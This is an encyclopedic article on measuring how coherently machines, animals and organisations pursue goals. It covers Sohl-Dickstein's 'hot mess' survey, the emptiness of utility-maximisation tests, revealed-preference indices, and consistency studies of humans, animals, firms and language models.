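# Measuring the coherence of goal-directed behaviour in machines, animals and organisations

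## What coherence means here, and why it is hard to measure

In the study of goal-directed behaviour, coherence is the degree to which an entity's actions fit the pursuit of one goal or a consistent set of goals. The entity can be a machine, an organism, a colony or an organisation. Economists study coherence when they check whether a shopper's purchases fit any stable set of preferences. Psychologists study it when they ask whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit, and AI researchers when they try to work out whether a language model that failed at a task was pursuing something else or was merely erratic. Each field has its own measures. People also make comparisons across fields, calling a start-up "more focused" than a ministry or a dog "more single-minded" than its owner, but there is no accepted measure for such comparisons.

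### A survey of sixty entities

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to put these entities on one scale in a blog post called *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*. He wanted to test an assumption he saw in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, that a machine much cleverer than people would also pursue its goal much more consistently. He suspected instead that "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess", meaning that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

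Sohl-Dickstein recruited fourteen people he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed sixty entities in total, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, then sorted all sixty by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them.

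The intelligence raters were asked "How intelligent is this entity?" and told that this meant its capability, not how effectively it used its intelligence. The coherence raters got one question in three wordings, which Sohl-Dickstein hoped would make it less ambiguous: how far the behaviour can be explained "as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Raters were to judge machine-learning models by their behaviour on tasks after training, not during it.

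When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the ranks, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held separately among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. But raters ranked machine-learning models far lower for coherence than living creatures they judged equally intelligent. He was wary of reading much into such gaps between groups, because at least one rater had ranked every organisation above every individual human for intelligence, reasoning that organisations consist of humans and that there seemed no other way to compare them.

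Intelligence raters produced similar orderings, even across categories, while coherence raters often produced quite different ones. Although the averages still showed a trend larger than their error bars, Sohl-Dickstein took the disagreement as a reason to doubt what the coherence question was measuring, and he called the exercise a pilot.

The way people compiled the lists is another reason for caution. The person who listed humans did not want to name anyone known for stupidity, so the people listed are all of about average intelligence or above. People writing lists from memory also tend to choose notable examples. If an entity can become notable by being either clever or single-minded, the two traits will tend to be negatively correlated among notable entities, even if they are unrelated in general.

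### What the raters may have been ranking

The three wordings describe different properties. A commenter on a 2026 critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that the wordings about a utility function and about a set of goals both suggest an entity that wants something fairly specific. A thermostat fits that description better than Google does. The hot-mess wording concerns whether the parts of an entity work against each other. The commenter's example is a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same kind of commitment without learning from it. Such a person may have a single goal, such as getting fit, and still undermine it every year, while someone with many unrelated interests may never get in their own way.

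Even the two goal wordings, which are nearly equivalent mathematically, can lead to different ratings in practice. A hospital treats patients, trains doctors and runs trials. If it trades these aims off at fixed rates, their weighted sum is a single fixed utility function, and the hospital could in principle score perfectly on that wording. A rater who takes "single" to mean "simple" will still mark it down. The survey's average may therefore pool answers about simplicity, consistency and self-sabotage. Because every coherence rater saw all three wordings together, we cannot tell from the data whether the negative relation would hold under each alone. Sohl-Dickstein proposed varying the definition between groups of raters as a next step.

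He also raised the most serious objection to surveys of this kind, which is that people may rank cleverer entities as less coherent simply because they cannot follow what those entities are doing. The rankings would then partly reflect how well the raters can recognise a plan. He suggested that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones and look less so only because we understand a smaller share of what a crow does.

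*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in language models, defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a repeated mistake. Its appendix restates the 2023 survey, reverses the coherence ranks and calls the result error-incoherence. But no rater in the survey judged whether the US government or an ant repeats its mistakes. One of the paper's authors, replying to the critique of it, agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what the experiments measured and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact one. That name suits the experiments but not the survey, whose raters answered a much vaguer question.

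Sohl-Dickstein wanted to replace opinion with measurement and sketched two ways to do it. For machine-learning models, researchers could test how well performance holds up under small changes to the task or to the random seed of training. For organisms and organisations, they could find the most limiting resource (food, time, money, staff) and estimate what share of it an organism devotes to survival and reproduction, or an organisation to its mission. He thought finding the right measure would be "a major research contribution on its own".

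### Terms

We can define our terms using the example of a rat in a maze with three junctions. The rat can turn left or right at each junction, and food lies at the end of the path left-left-left.

An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, such as the rat reaching the food. A *history* is the complete record, in order, of what the rat perceived and did during a run. Three two-way turns give eight possible histories if we count only the turns. A *goal* is something that behaviour might be for, usually an outcome to bring about. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Here it might give 1 to reaching the food and 0 to every other dead end. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the rat turns left with probability 0.9 at every junction, it reaches the food with probability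 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, compared with 1/8 for a rat that turns at random.

A *stated goal* is one that the entity declares or that someone else sets for it. Examples are an instruction to a language model, a company's mission statement, and an experimenter's stipulation that the rat's goal is to find the food. An *inferred goal* is one that an observer infers from the entity's behaviour. Someone who watches the rat for a week and repeatedly sees it end up in the same dark corner may infer that it is looking for darkness. The stated and inferred goals can differ without the entity being any less consistent.

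*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from undirected or habitual behaviour by whether the system can specify actions towards a given objective, for instance through a policy. The distinction has to depend on the actions being directed towards the objective, because under the definition above anything that acts has a policy, including a machine that twitches at random.

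Coherence is easy to confuse with intelligence, capability and effectiveness. Intelligence, roughly skill at learning and solving problems, is one source of *capability*, which is what an entity could achieve if it applied itself fully. Money is another source, so a company that isn't very intelligent can still be very capable. Coherence concerns how the entity uses whatever capability it has. Sohl-Dickstein suggested a rough formula in which an entity's effective capability equals its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entity has 10 units of capability and applies 90 per cent of them coherently, while another has 100 and applies 30 per cent. The first has 9 effective units and the second has 30, even though the second is less coherent. An entity whose capability grows can therefore become more effective while becoming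 less coherent, so results alone are not enough to measure coherence.

Another commenter on the 2026 critique proposed two terms for this distinction. "Relative coherence" is how well an entity coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve, and "absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together at all. The commenter thought Google was probably more coherent in the relative sense when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more now.

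A third mistake is to confuse coherence with having good goals. A burglar who spends a year planning one break-in is highly coherent. In Sohl-Dickstein's account, an AI system can go wrong by narrowly pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no consistent goal, and only the second is a failure of coherence.

### Why "it maximises some utility function" is an empty test

The survey's first wording looks as if it could be turned into an exact test. Economists and decision theorists already describe a rational agent as one that maximises a utility function, so one might say that an entity is coherent if its behaviour maximises one. The trouble is that every behaviour does. The argument needs three premises:

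1. An entity is coherent if there is at least one utility function that its behaviour maximises.
2. A utility function may assign its numbers to whole histories, and not only to end results.
3. Any assignment of numbers to histories is allowed.

Now take any entity and write down the history that actually occurred; call it h\*. Define a utility function U by

U(h) = 1 if h = h\*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.

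No history scores more than 1, and h\* scores 1, so the entity did as well as possible by the standard of U. By premise 1, it is coherent. The argument doesn't depend on what the entity did, so it works for all entities. For example, if the rat goes left-right-left and finds an empty corner, a U that gives that history 1 and the other seven 0 makes the rat's behaviour optimal, and therefore coherent.

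An entity still passes the test if chance in its surroundings helped produce h\*, because it could score 1 only by taking exactly the actions in h\*, and it took them. It also passes if we know its whole policy, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. We can award a point at each step for any action that the policy takes with positive probability in that situation, and no point for any other action. The policy then earns a point at every step, which is the maximum, so even a robot whose motors run on random numbers passes.

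An even simpler construction gives every outcome the same number, so that all behaviour ties for best. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this point to work by Russell in 1998 and by Ng and Russell in 2000 on recovering an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

In AI safety the argument is best known from a 2018 post by Rohin Shah. He was answering people who concluded from coherence theorems that a sufficiently intelligent machine would relentlessly pursue goals. The standard example is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the average value of some utility function. A reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarises his argument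 as follows: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts the logic but argues that Shah missed an important connection between the theorem and goal-directed behaviour. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also accepts that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

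Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah about what coherence arguments imply for AI. She argued that entities come under pressure to become more goal-directed. Even if she is right, measuring how far a given entity has moved in that direction would require a test that some entities fail.

### Four ways out

A useful measure has to stop the observer from choosing a utility function to fit whatever behaviour occurs. The simplest way is to fix the goal from outside. If the rat's goal is to find the food, then left-right-left counts as a failure. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with definite right answers for this reason, since a repeated answer can be called a mistake only against a target. When they asked models open-ended safety questions with no single correct reply, they could report how much the answers varied but not how far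 off they were. The drawback of fixing the goal is that an entity pursuing a different one looks incoherent, so a rat that heads for the dark corner on every run scores zero.

Another approach leaves the goal open but restricts what it may refer to, for example by requiring that utility depend only on where the rat ends up, not on its route or the whole history. A single run to the empty corner still fits a preference for that corner, so the restriction matters only over repeated runs. If the rat knows the maze and ends up in different corners on different days, no strict preference for one corner explains its behaviour. But a utility function that ranks all corners equally still fits, so the observer has to forbid that as well. The restriction also excludes some real goals that concern history, such as a pilgrim's goal of reaching a shrine on foot, for which walking instead of taking the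 bus is not wasted effort.

Penalising complicated goals seems closer to what people mean when they call a goal contrived. Writing down the function that rewards exactly h\* requires writing down h\* itself, so the description grows with every day of observation, whereas "Go where the food is" stays the same length. A short goal that predicts a long record is therefore some evidence that the goal is not contrived. But the length of a description depends on the language used, and preferring short descriptions again ranks the thermostat above Google. Abel and colleagues list Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, among the principles researchers have used to narrow down the possible goals, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents".

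The last approach tests whether choices from a limited set of options are consistent with each other, without specifying a goal. Suppose the rat chooses between two corners at a time. If it picks the dark corner over the one with food, the one with food over the open one, and the open one over the dark one, no ranking of the three fits its choices and it fails the test. An observer could explain away any such cycle by treating Tuesday's dark corner as a different option from Monday's, so the test requires agreement on which options count as the same. It also assumes that the rat's preferences stay the same between choices. Passing shows only that some ranking fits these choices, not that the rat pursues anything outside the test.

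### What to ask of a measure

All four solutions require the observer to decide something that the behaviour alone does not determine. Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of any measurement of agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They say the observer must decide where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call a set of such decisions a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof is still to come. It means that two coherence scores are comparable only if their frames match, though it does not imply that all frames are equally good. The measures in this field differ mostly in how they answer four questions.

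Whether behaviour counts as coherent can depend on who supplies the goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Its owner will say that it fails at its job, while an observer free to infer a goal can say that it pursues 20 degrees with perfect consistency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because it makes behaviour the definition of agency, and that behaviour can mislead about what goes on inside. Inferring goals carries the same risk of circularity. If the observer infers a goal from some behaviour and then scores the same behaviour against it, we learn little from a good score.

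How coherent an entity appears can depend on where we draw its boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An ant can look aimless while its colony does not, and a company's score may depend on whether its contractors count. For language models, the choice of boundary can by itself determine the result. The network produces probabilities for the next word, and a random number generator then picks one. If the entity includes both, its answers to the same prompt vary between attempts, but the network alone gives the same probabilities every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the variation then comes from outside the entity.

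A coherence score depends on the baseline, the behaviour that the measure treats as showing no pursuit of the goal. The rat that turns left nine times in ten reaches the food with probability 0.729, so it looks purposeful compared with random turning, which succeeds with probability 0.125. But a rat that always turns left out of habit, and would do so in any maze, reaches the food every time. If that habit is the baseline, the first rat's score is negative.

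Finally, a measure that counts successes will record a gain in capability as a gain in coherence. If a rat's sense of smell improves, its success rate may rise from 0.729 to 0.95, although it wants the food no more than before and tries no harder. A larger budget can have the same effect for a company, as can a better search tool for a language model. To separate capability from coherence, the observer needs an estimate of what the entity could have achieved with full effort, and for a crow or a ministry that estimate may be harder to get than the score.

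## Consistency among choices

An observer can check whether an entity's choices are consistent without knowing what it wants. Economists have tested shoppers this way since the mid-twentieth century. If someone buys tea when coffee was equally affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for tea, and a later purchase may agree with that preference or contradict it.

### Cycles

The clearest contradiction is an intransitive cycle, in which an entity chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, as in the example of the rat and its three corners. Preferences are *transitive* if an entity that chooses A over B and B over C always chooses A over C too. To measure transitivity, a researcher offers many pairs of options, checks every set of three options for cycles, and reports the share of sets that contain one.

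Three options make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, two of which are cycles. An entity that flips a coin for every pair will therefore produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples on average, which is the natural baseline.

A low share of cycles can result from a strong preference as well as from an orderly one. Suppose an entity ranks A above B above C and picks the higher-ranked option in any pair with probability p. The chance that its choices form a cycle is p(1 − p), which is 24 per cent if p is 0.6 and about 5 per cent if p is 0.95. The ranking is the same in both cases, but an entity with the higher p cares more about it or makes fewer mistakes.

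### Budgets and Afriat's theorem

Many choices are about how much of each thing to have, and economists study these with budgets. In each observation t, the entity faces a list of prices p_t and spends its whole budget on a bundle of goods x_t. At those prices, any bundle x costs p_t·x, the sum of each price times the quantity of that good.

If the entity bought x_t when x_s would have cost no more (p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t), economists call x_t *directly revealed preferred* to x_s. Chains count too. If x_1 is directly revealed preferred to x_2, and x_2 to x_3, then x_1 is revealed preferred to x_3. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, in the form given by Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, is then

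if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

In words, if the entity's choices rank bundle A at least as high as bundle B, then A must not have been cheaper than B when the entity bought B. Otherwise the entity could have bought A, which it ranked at least as high, and had money left over.

Suppose an entity has a budget of 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (2, 1) it buys the bundle (4, 2), which costs 2×4 + 1×2 = 10, although (2, 4) would have cost 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. At prices (1, 2) it buys (2, 4), which costs 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, although (4, 2) would have cost 1×4 + 2×2 = 8. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4) and the second reveals the opposite, so the choices violate the axiom.

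Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, connects the axiom to utility. For any finite set of purchases, the axiom holds if and only if the purchases maximise some utility function that is continuous, concave (roughly, extra units add less and less) and higher for larger bundles. The link between the two runs through a set of inequalities. For every pair of observations there must be numbers u_t, the utility of bundle t, and λ_t > 0, the value of extra money at that moment, such that

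u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

For the two purchases above, the inequalities are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function of the permitted kind fits the purchases.

The theorem limits which utility functions count, so it avoids the problem that every behaviour maximises some utility function. Utility may depend only on the bundle, not on the date or earlier purchases, and more must be better than less, which rules out giving every bundle the same utility. As Andrews points out, once an entity's choices satisfy the axiom, no further test of the same data can show that it failed to maximise a utility function within these limits.

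### Scoring how far choices fall short

An entity's purchases either satisfy the axiom or break it, and over many purchases most entities break it somewhere. Afriat's *efficiency index*, which economists usually call the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI, gives a score from 0 to 1. The calculation multiplies each budget by a fraction e, so that buying x_t counts as evidence that x_t is preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost no more than e times the money spent. As e falls, fewer comparisons count and contradictions disappear. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no contradictions.

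In the worked example, an e of 0.9 shrinks each budget to 9. Each rejected bundle cost 8, which is still less than the budget, so the contradiction remains. At an e of 0.8, each budget equals the cost of the rejected bundle and the contradiction disappears, so the efficiency index is 0.8. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret the shortfall from 1 as the largest share of the budget that a decision maker wastes through inconsistent choices, here a fifth.

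The *money pump index*, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, adds up the money at stake around a whole cycle. For purchases x_1 to x_n, each directly revealed preferred to the next and the last to the first, it is

[p_1·(x_1 − x_2) + p_2·(x_2 − x_3) + … + p_n·(x_n − x_1)] / [p_1·x_1 + … + p_n·x_n].

In the example, the index is (2 + 2)/20 = 0.2, which is the share of its spending that the entity could have saved. It spent 20 in total on one bundle of each kind. If it had bought (2, 4) at the first prices and (4, 2) at the second, it would have had the same goods for 16. When the data contain many cycles, researchers average the index over them or report the largest value.

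Here the two indices agree, but they can rank entities in opposite orders. All three entities in this table have a budget of 10 at each set of prices and break the axiom.

| Bought at prices (2, 1) | Bought at prices (1, 2) | Cost of the first bundle at the second prices | Cost of the second bundle at the first prices | Efficiency index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
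| (5, 0) | (3, 3.5) | 5 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.275 |
| (5, 0) | (3⅓, 3⅓) | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |

The entity in the second row is more coherent than the one in the first row by the efficiency index, but less coherent by the money pump index. The efficiency index depends only on the weakest link in a cycle, which breaks when the budgets are trimmed by 5 per cent. The money pump index also includes the other link, where the entity paid 10 when something it ranked higher cost 5.

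The third row shows a flaw in the efficiency index that Andrews describes. The index is a perfect 1 even though the axiom fails, because one comparison holds with exact equality and any trim, however small, removes it. Andrews proves that this has zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range. The money pump index doesn't have that flaw, but it can jump. If the entity in the third row had bought (3.4, 3.3) instead, the bundle would have cost 10.1 at the first prices, so there would have been no contradiction and the index would have dropped from 0.25 to 0.

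### Why a few budgets prove little

A high score is evidence of consistent preferences only if an entity without them would have scored lower. The two budgets above are a weak test, because an entity that picks a point at random along each budget line passes eight times in nine. The lines cross at (3⅓, 3⅓), and a contradiction occurs only if both choices fall on the part of their own line that lies inside the other budget. That part is a third of each line, so the probability of a contradiction is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

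Some pairs of budgets can't reveal inconsistent choices. For example, if the budget doubles while prices stay the same, one budget line lies wholly inside the other. Adding budgets that cross helps quickly, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of budgets. Two budgets make one pair, 10 make 45 and 25 make 300. If each pair had an independent 1/9 chance of exposing a random chooser, about 0.5 per cent of random choosers would show no inconsistency across 10 budgets. The pairs aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, and economists usually simulate random choosers on the actual budgets for comparison.

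### People and households

The best-known use of the efficiency index on the general public is an experiment in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). According to a 2013 working-paper version, the researchers recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, and the computer drew a new budget line each time. At the end, the computer selected one round and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and the person received 0.25 euros for each point in that account.

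The index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical person's contradictions. Older participants averaged 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with 18 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. The estimate barely changed with further controls, but the correlation does not show whether being consistent increases wealth or managing wealth makes people more consistent.

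A score of 1 does not guarantee good judgement. Someone who always puts every point in the first account gets a perfect score, because their choices maximise the number of points in that account. Yet both accounts were equally likely to pay out, and the first was often more expensive. Twenty-nine participants put all their points in the first account almost every time. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped. The swap should make no difference to someone who only wants money. The average index fell to 0.733 on the combined data. This stricter score requires assuming that people care about money and not about which account it comes from, whereas the original score required no assumption about their goal.

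Scores from different tests are hard to compare. An earlier laboratory study used a more demanding test, with 50 budgets, and found a higher average score of 0.954 among 93 students and staff at Berkeley. The harder test can't explain the higher scores, so the difference probably has more to do with who took part and where. Perfect consistency is rare even in university laboratories. Dembo and colleagues analysed choices among three accounts and found that only 20 of 154 people satisfied the axiom exactly.

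Data from real shops raise a different difficulty, because the results can depend on how researchers prepare the data. Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to supermarket purchases and found many contradictions, most of them small. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, estimated that 1,664 Danish households wasted almost half of their day-to-day budgets. One important difference, according to Crawford and Pless, is that the earlier work merged daily purchases into months and individual products into a few broad groups, while they kept every barcode and every day separate. Merging hides contradictions and adds assumptions. Keeping everything separate leaves most prices unknown, 98 per cent of them in the Danish data, because the records show a price only when the household buys the product.

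Daily data also make ordinary behaviour look inconsistent. A household that bought coffee on Monday doesn't need it on Tuesday, whatever the price. Crawford and Pless reply that if the waste were just an artefact of daily data, it would not be related to people's feelings, and they found that people who reported stress or worry wasted less. This is some evidence that the measure picks up something real, but worried people may also shop on a more regular schedule or stockpile less, and that alone could improve their scores.

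### Animals

Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos gave capuchin monkeys the budget test in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006). They taught a small group of monkeys to trade tokens for food and gave them a budget to spend on two kinds. Then they made one food cheaper and reduced the number of tokens to compensate. If a monkey can still just afford its old basket, the axiom rules out buying more of the other food, because the monkey could have afforded that new basket before and chose the old one instead. The monkeys bought more of the cheaper food. This is some evidence that their choices were consistent, but an erratic monkey would have had a fair chance of passing a test with two foods and few price changes.

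The same monkeys were less consistent when choosing between gambles. One seller showed a monkey one piece of apple and sometimes added a second. Another showed two and sometimes took one away. Both handed over one or two pieces with equal probability, but the monkeys preferred the seller who started with one. This preference makes no sense if the options are amounts of apple, since both sellers offered the same gamble, but the offers did differ if losing a piece that was on show is bad in itself.

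Even an organism without a brain can have transitive preferences. Slime moulds are single-celled organisms that creep towards food and avoid light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011), Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered them foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were. The slime moulds ranked the options consistently, but adding an inferior option could change their preference between the others. A test that looked only for cycles would miss this violation of a separate requirement, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that the choice between A and B should not depend on whether a third option is on offer.

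Some animals do make intransitive choices. Thomas Waite (2001) let grey jays choose between raisins placed at different distances inside tubes. The birds preferred one raisin close by to two further in, and two to three further in still, but they did not prefer the one to the three. Sharoni Shafir (1994) found intransitive choices among honeybees visiting artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. In both experiments, options that were better in one quality were worse in another. An animal that compares options quality by quality, and ignores small differences, can choose inconsistently even without randomness. For the jays, each step up in distance mattered more than one extra raisin, but two extra raisins may have mattered more than both steps together.

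### Firms

Economists usually assume that a firm's goal is profit and test whether its decisions are consistent with that goal. Hal Varian set out the method in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis* (1984). To be consistent, the plan a firm carried out in each period must earn at least as much profit at that period's prices as any plan it carried out in another period would have.

In May, a hypothetical bakery sells loaves for 2 each and pays 10 for an hour of labour. It makes 100 loaves with 10 hours of labour, for a profit of 200 − 100 = 100. In June, a loaf sells for 3, labour still costs 10, and the bakery makes 80 loaves with 9 hours, for a profit of 240 − 90 = 150. Repeating the May plan in June would have earned 300 − 100 = 200, which is 50 more, so the bakery fails the test. One comparison is enough because the observer has already assumed that the bakery is trying to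 maximise profit. The test for a shopper doesn't assume a particular goal, so a shopper fails only when purchases contradict each other.

The test assumes that the bakery could have repeated its May plan. If the oven broke in June, the bakery made no mistake. If the baker cut production to spend more time with her children, she failed to maximise profit but may still have been consistent. Allen Featherstone and colleagues (1995) applied such tests to farms in Kansas and found violations of both profit maximisation and cost minimisation. Such results can't distinguish a farm that pursues profit badly from one that also pursues something else. A firm is also a group of people, and majority votes can cycle even if every voter is consistent.

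### Language models

Language models suit these tests well because researchers can ask them thousands of questions at little cost and without tiring them. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and food and found average efficiency indices above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than those of people in similar experiments. He adds that these tests had two goods and relatively few budgets, and expects richer tests to be harder to pass. In a 2025 study he cites, telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist, substantially lowered its compliance with the axiom. Andrews suggests keeping to one role within each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch, because he is unsure whether answers given in different roles should agree.

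Cycles have received more attention since Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In each trial the model read two of these and answered "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. The researchers asked again with the order reversed and pooled the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome o has a random utility with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), so that

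P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this single set of utilities predicts a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences.

Predictions were more accurate for larger models, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest, compared with 25 per cent for coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. The results were weaker for open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, where the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

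These were *stated* preferences, and a model's answer had no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model picked one of two Quora-style questions and then had to answer it. In another, it picked between two work assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, and had to start on the one it chose. The experiments used 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions in ten categories and 720 pairs drawn from 180 tasks in nine industries.

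More capable models produced fewer cycles on the questions, with a correlation of r = −0.67 between a model's score on a general capability index and the logarithm of its share of cycles. Sohl-Dickstein's raters, by contrast, judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. More capable models also had stronger preferences (r = 0.51). Since stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even when the ranking is the same, the two findings are probably not independent.

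Another explanation is position bias. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Because the order was random, a model that always picks the first option is in effect flipping a coin for each pair, and about a quarter of its triples will be cycles. When two work tasks were otherwise equal, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first were 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had much less position bias on average.

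When Wang and colleagues excluded the models that would favour one position at least about 76 per cent of the time when choosing between equal options, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60 for the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, the same exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no relation.

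Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting values. This is fair as a description of the models' choices among tasks, but the cause of the cycles matters for what we conclude about capability. If weaker models cycle because they fail to compare the options at all, the trend shows that better models read both options more carefully, and is much weaker evidence that their preferences became more consistent. The smaller correlations seem a better guide to the consistency of preferences, but 13 or 14 models are too few to settle the question.

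Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found nearly perfect transitivity in a narrower setting. Twelve models chose between investments described only by their expected return and its standard deviation. The models ranked them consistently and rejected options that were clearly worse. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a third investment worse than one of the other two, could change how much a model favoured an option. The ranking mostly held, and these changes affected the choice only when two options were nearly tied. Latty and Beekman found much the same combination of orderly ranking and sensitivity to context in slime moulds, so very different kinds of entity can pass a transitivity test.

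### Does inconsistency have to cost anything?

Economists and AI researchers care about cycles largely because of the *money-pump argument*. Suppose an entity prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has A. A trader offers to swap its A for C for a small fee, and the entity accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers to swap C for B, and finally B for A, each for another fee. The entity has A again but has paid three fees, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Choi and colleagues cite this danger as a reason to treat consistency as a crucial test of decision quality. Buchanan and Foster worry about it for language models that manage other people's money, because the person who delegated the decision would bear the loss.

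The argument requires more than cyclic preferences. The preferences must stay the same throughout, the entity must be willing to pay for each swap, and a trader must know the cycle and control the order of offers. The entity must also judge each offer on its own, without remembering earlier swaps or anticipating later ones, whereas most people would become suspicious when the offers began to repeat.

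The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more general objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley argued that no theorem proves that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or else accept avoidable losses, although people in AI safety had often said that such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not show what happens to an agent whose preferences break its conditions. The claim about losses comes from separate money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions that an agent need not satisfy.

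His main example concerns *completeness*, the condition that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Imagine someone who finds a job in Paris and a job in Rome too different to rank, and who still can't rank them if the Paris job's pay is cut slightly. She might trade the original Paris job for Rome, then Rome for the lower-paid Paris job, which is worse than the job she gave up. She can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, even though she still has no complete ranking for a utility function to represent.

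The rule would also stop the trader's money pump. An entity that gives up A for C pays only that one fee, because it will refuse a later offer of B. It prefers A to B and has already turned A down.

Given Thornley's point, a consistency score is limited evidence of harm. If a researcher puts the job seeker through separate trials, she may choose Rome over Paris in one and the lower-paid Paris job over Rome in another. These choices form a cycle with her preference for better pay, which lowers her consistency score even though nobody could exploit her. The money pump index measures what a perfectly informed trader could in principle extract from an entity that treats every choice as new. Whether an entity loses anything in practice depends on its memory and foresight and on who it deals with.

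Inconsistency can still lose an entity money when no trader is involved. The entity that paid 20 for goods it could have had for 16 lost money this way, provided that it wanted the same things on both occasions.

### What the tests take for granted

Every measure in this family compares choices made at different times and assumes that tastes were stable between them. If the entity in the budget example wanted more of the first good on Monday and more of the second on Tuesday, each purchase may have been ideal when it was made, and the index of 0.8 would reflect the change in tastes.

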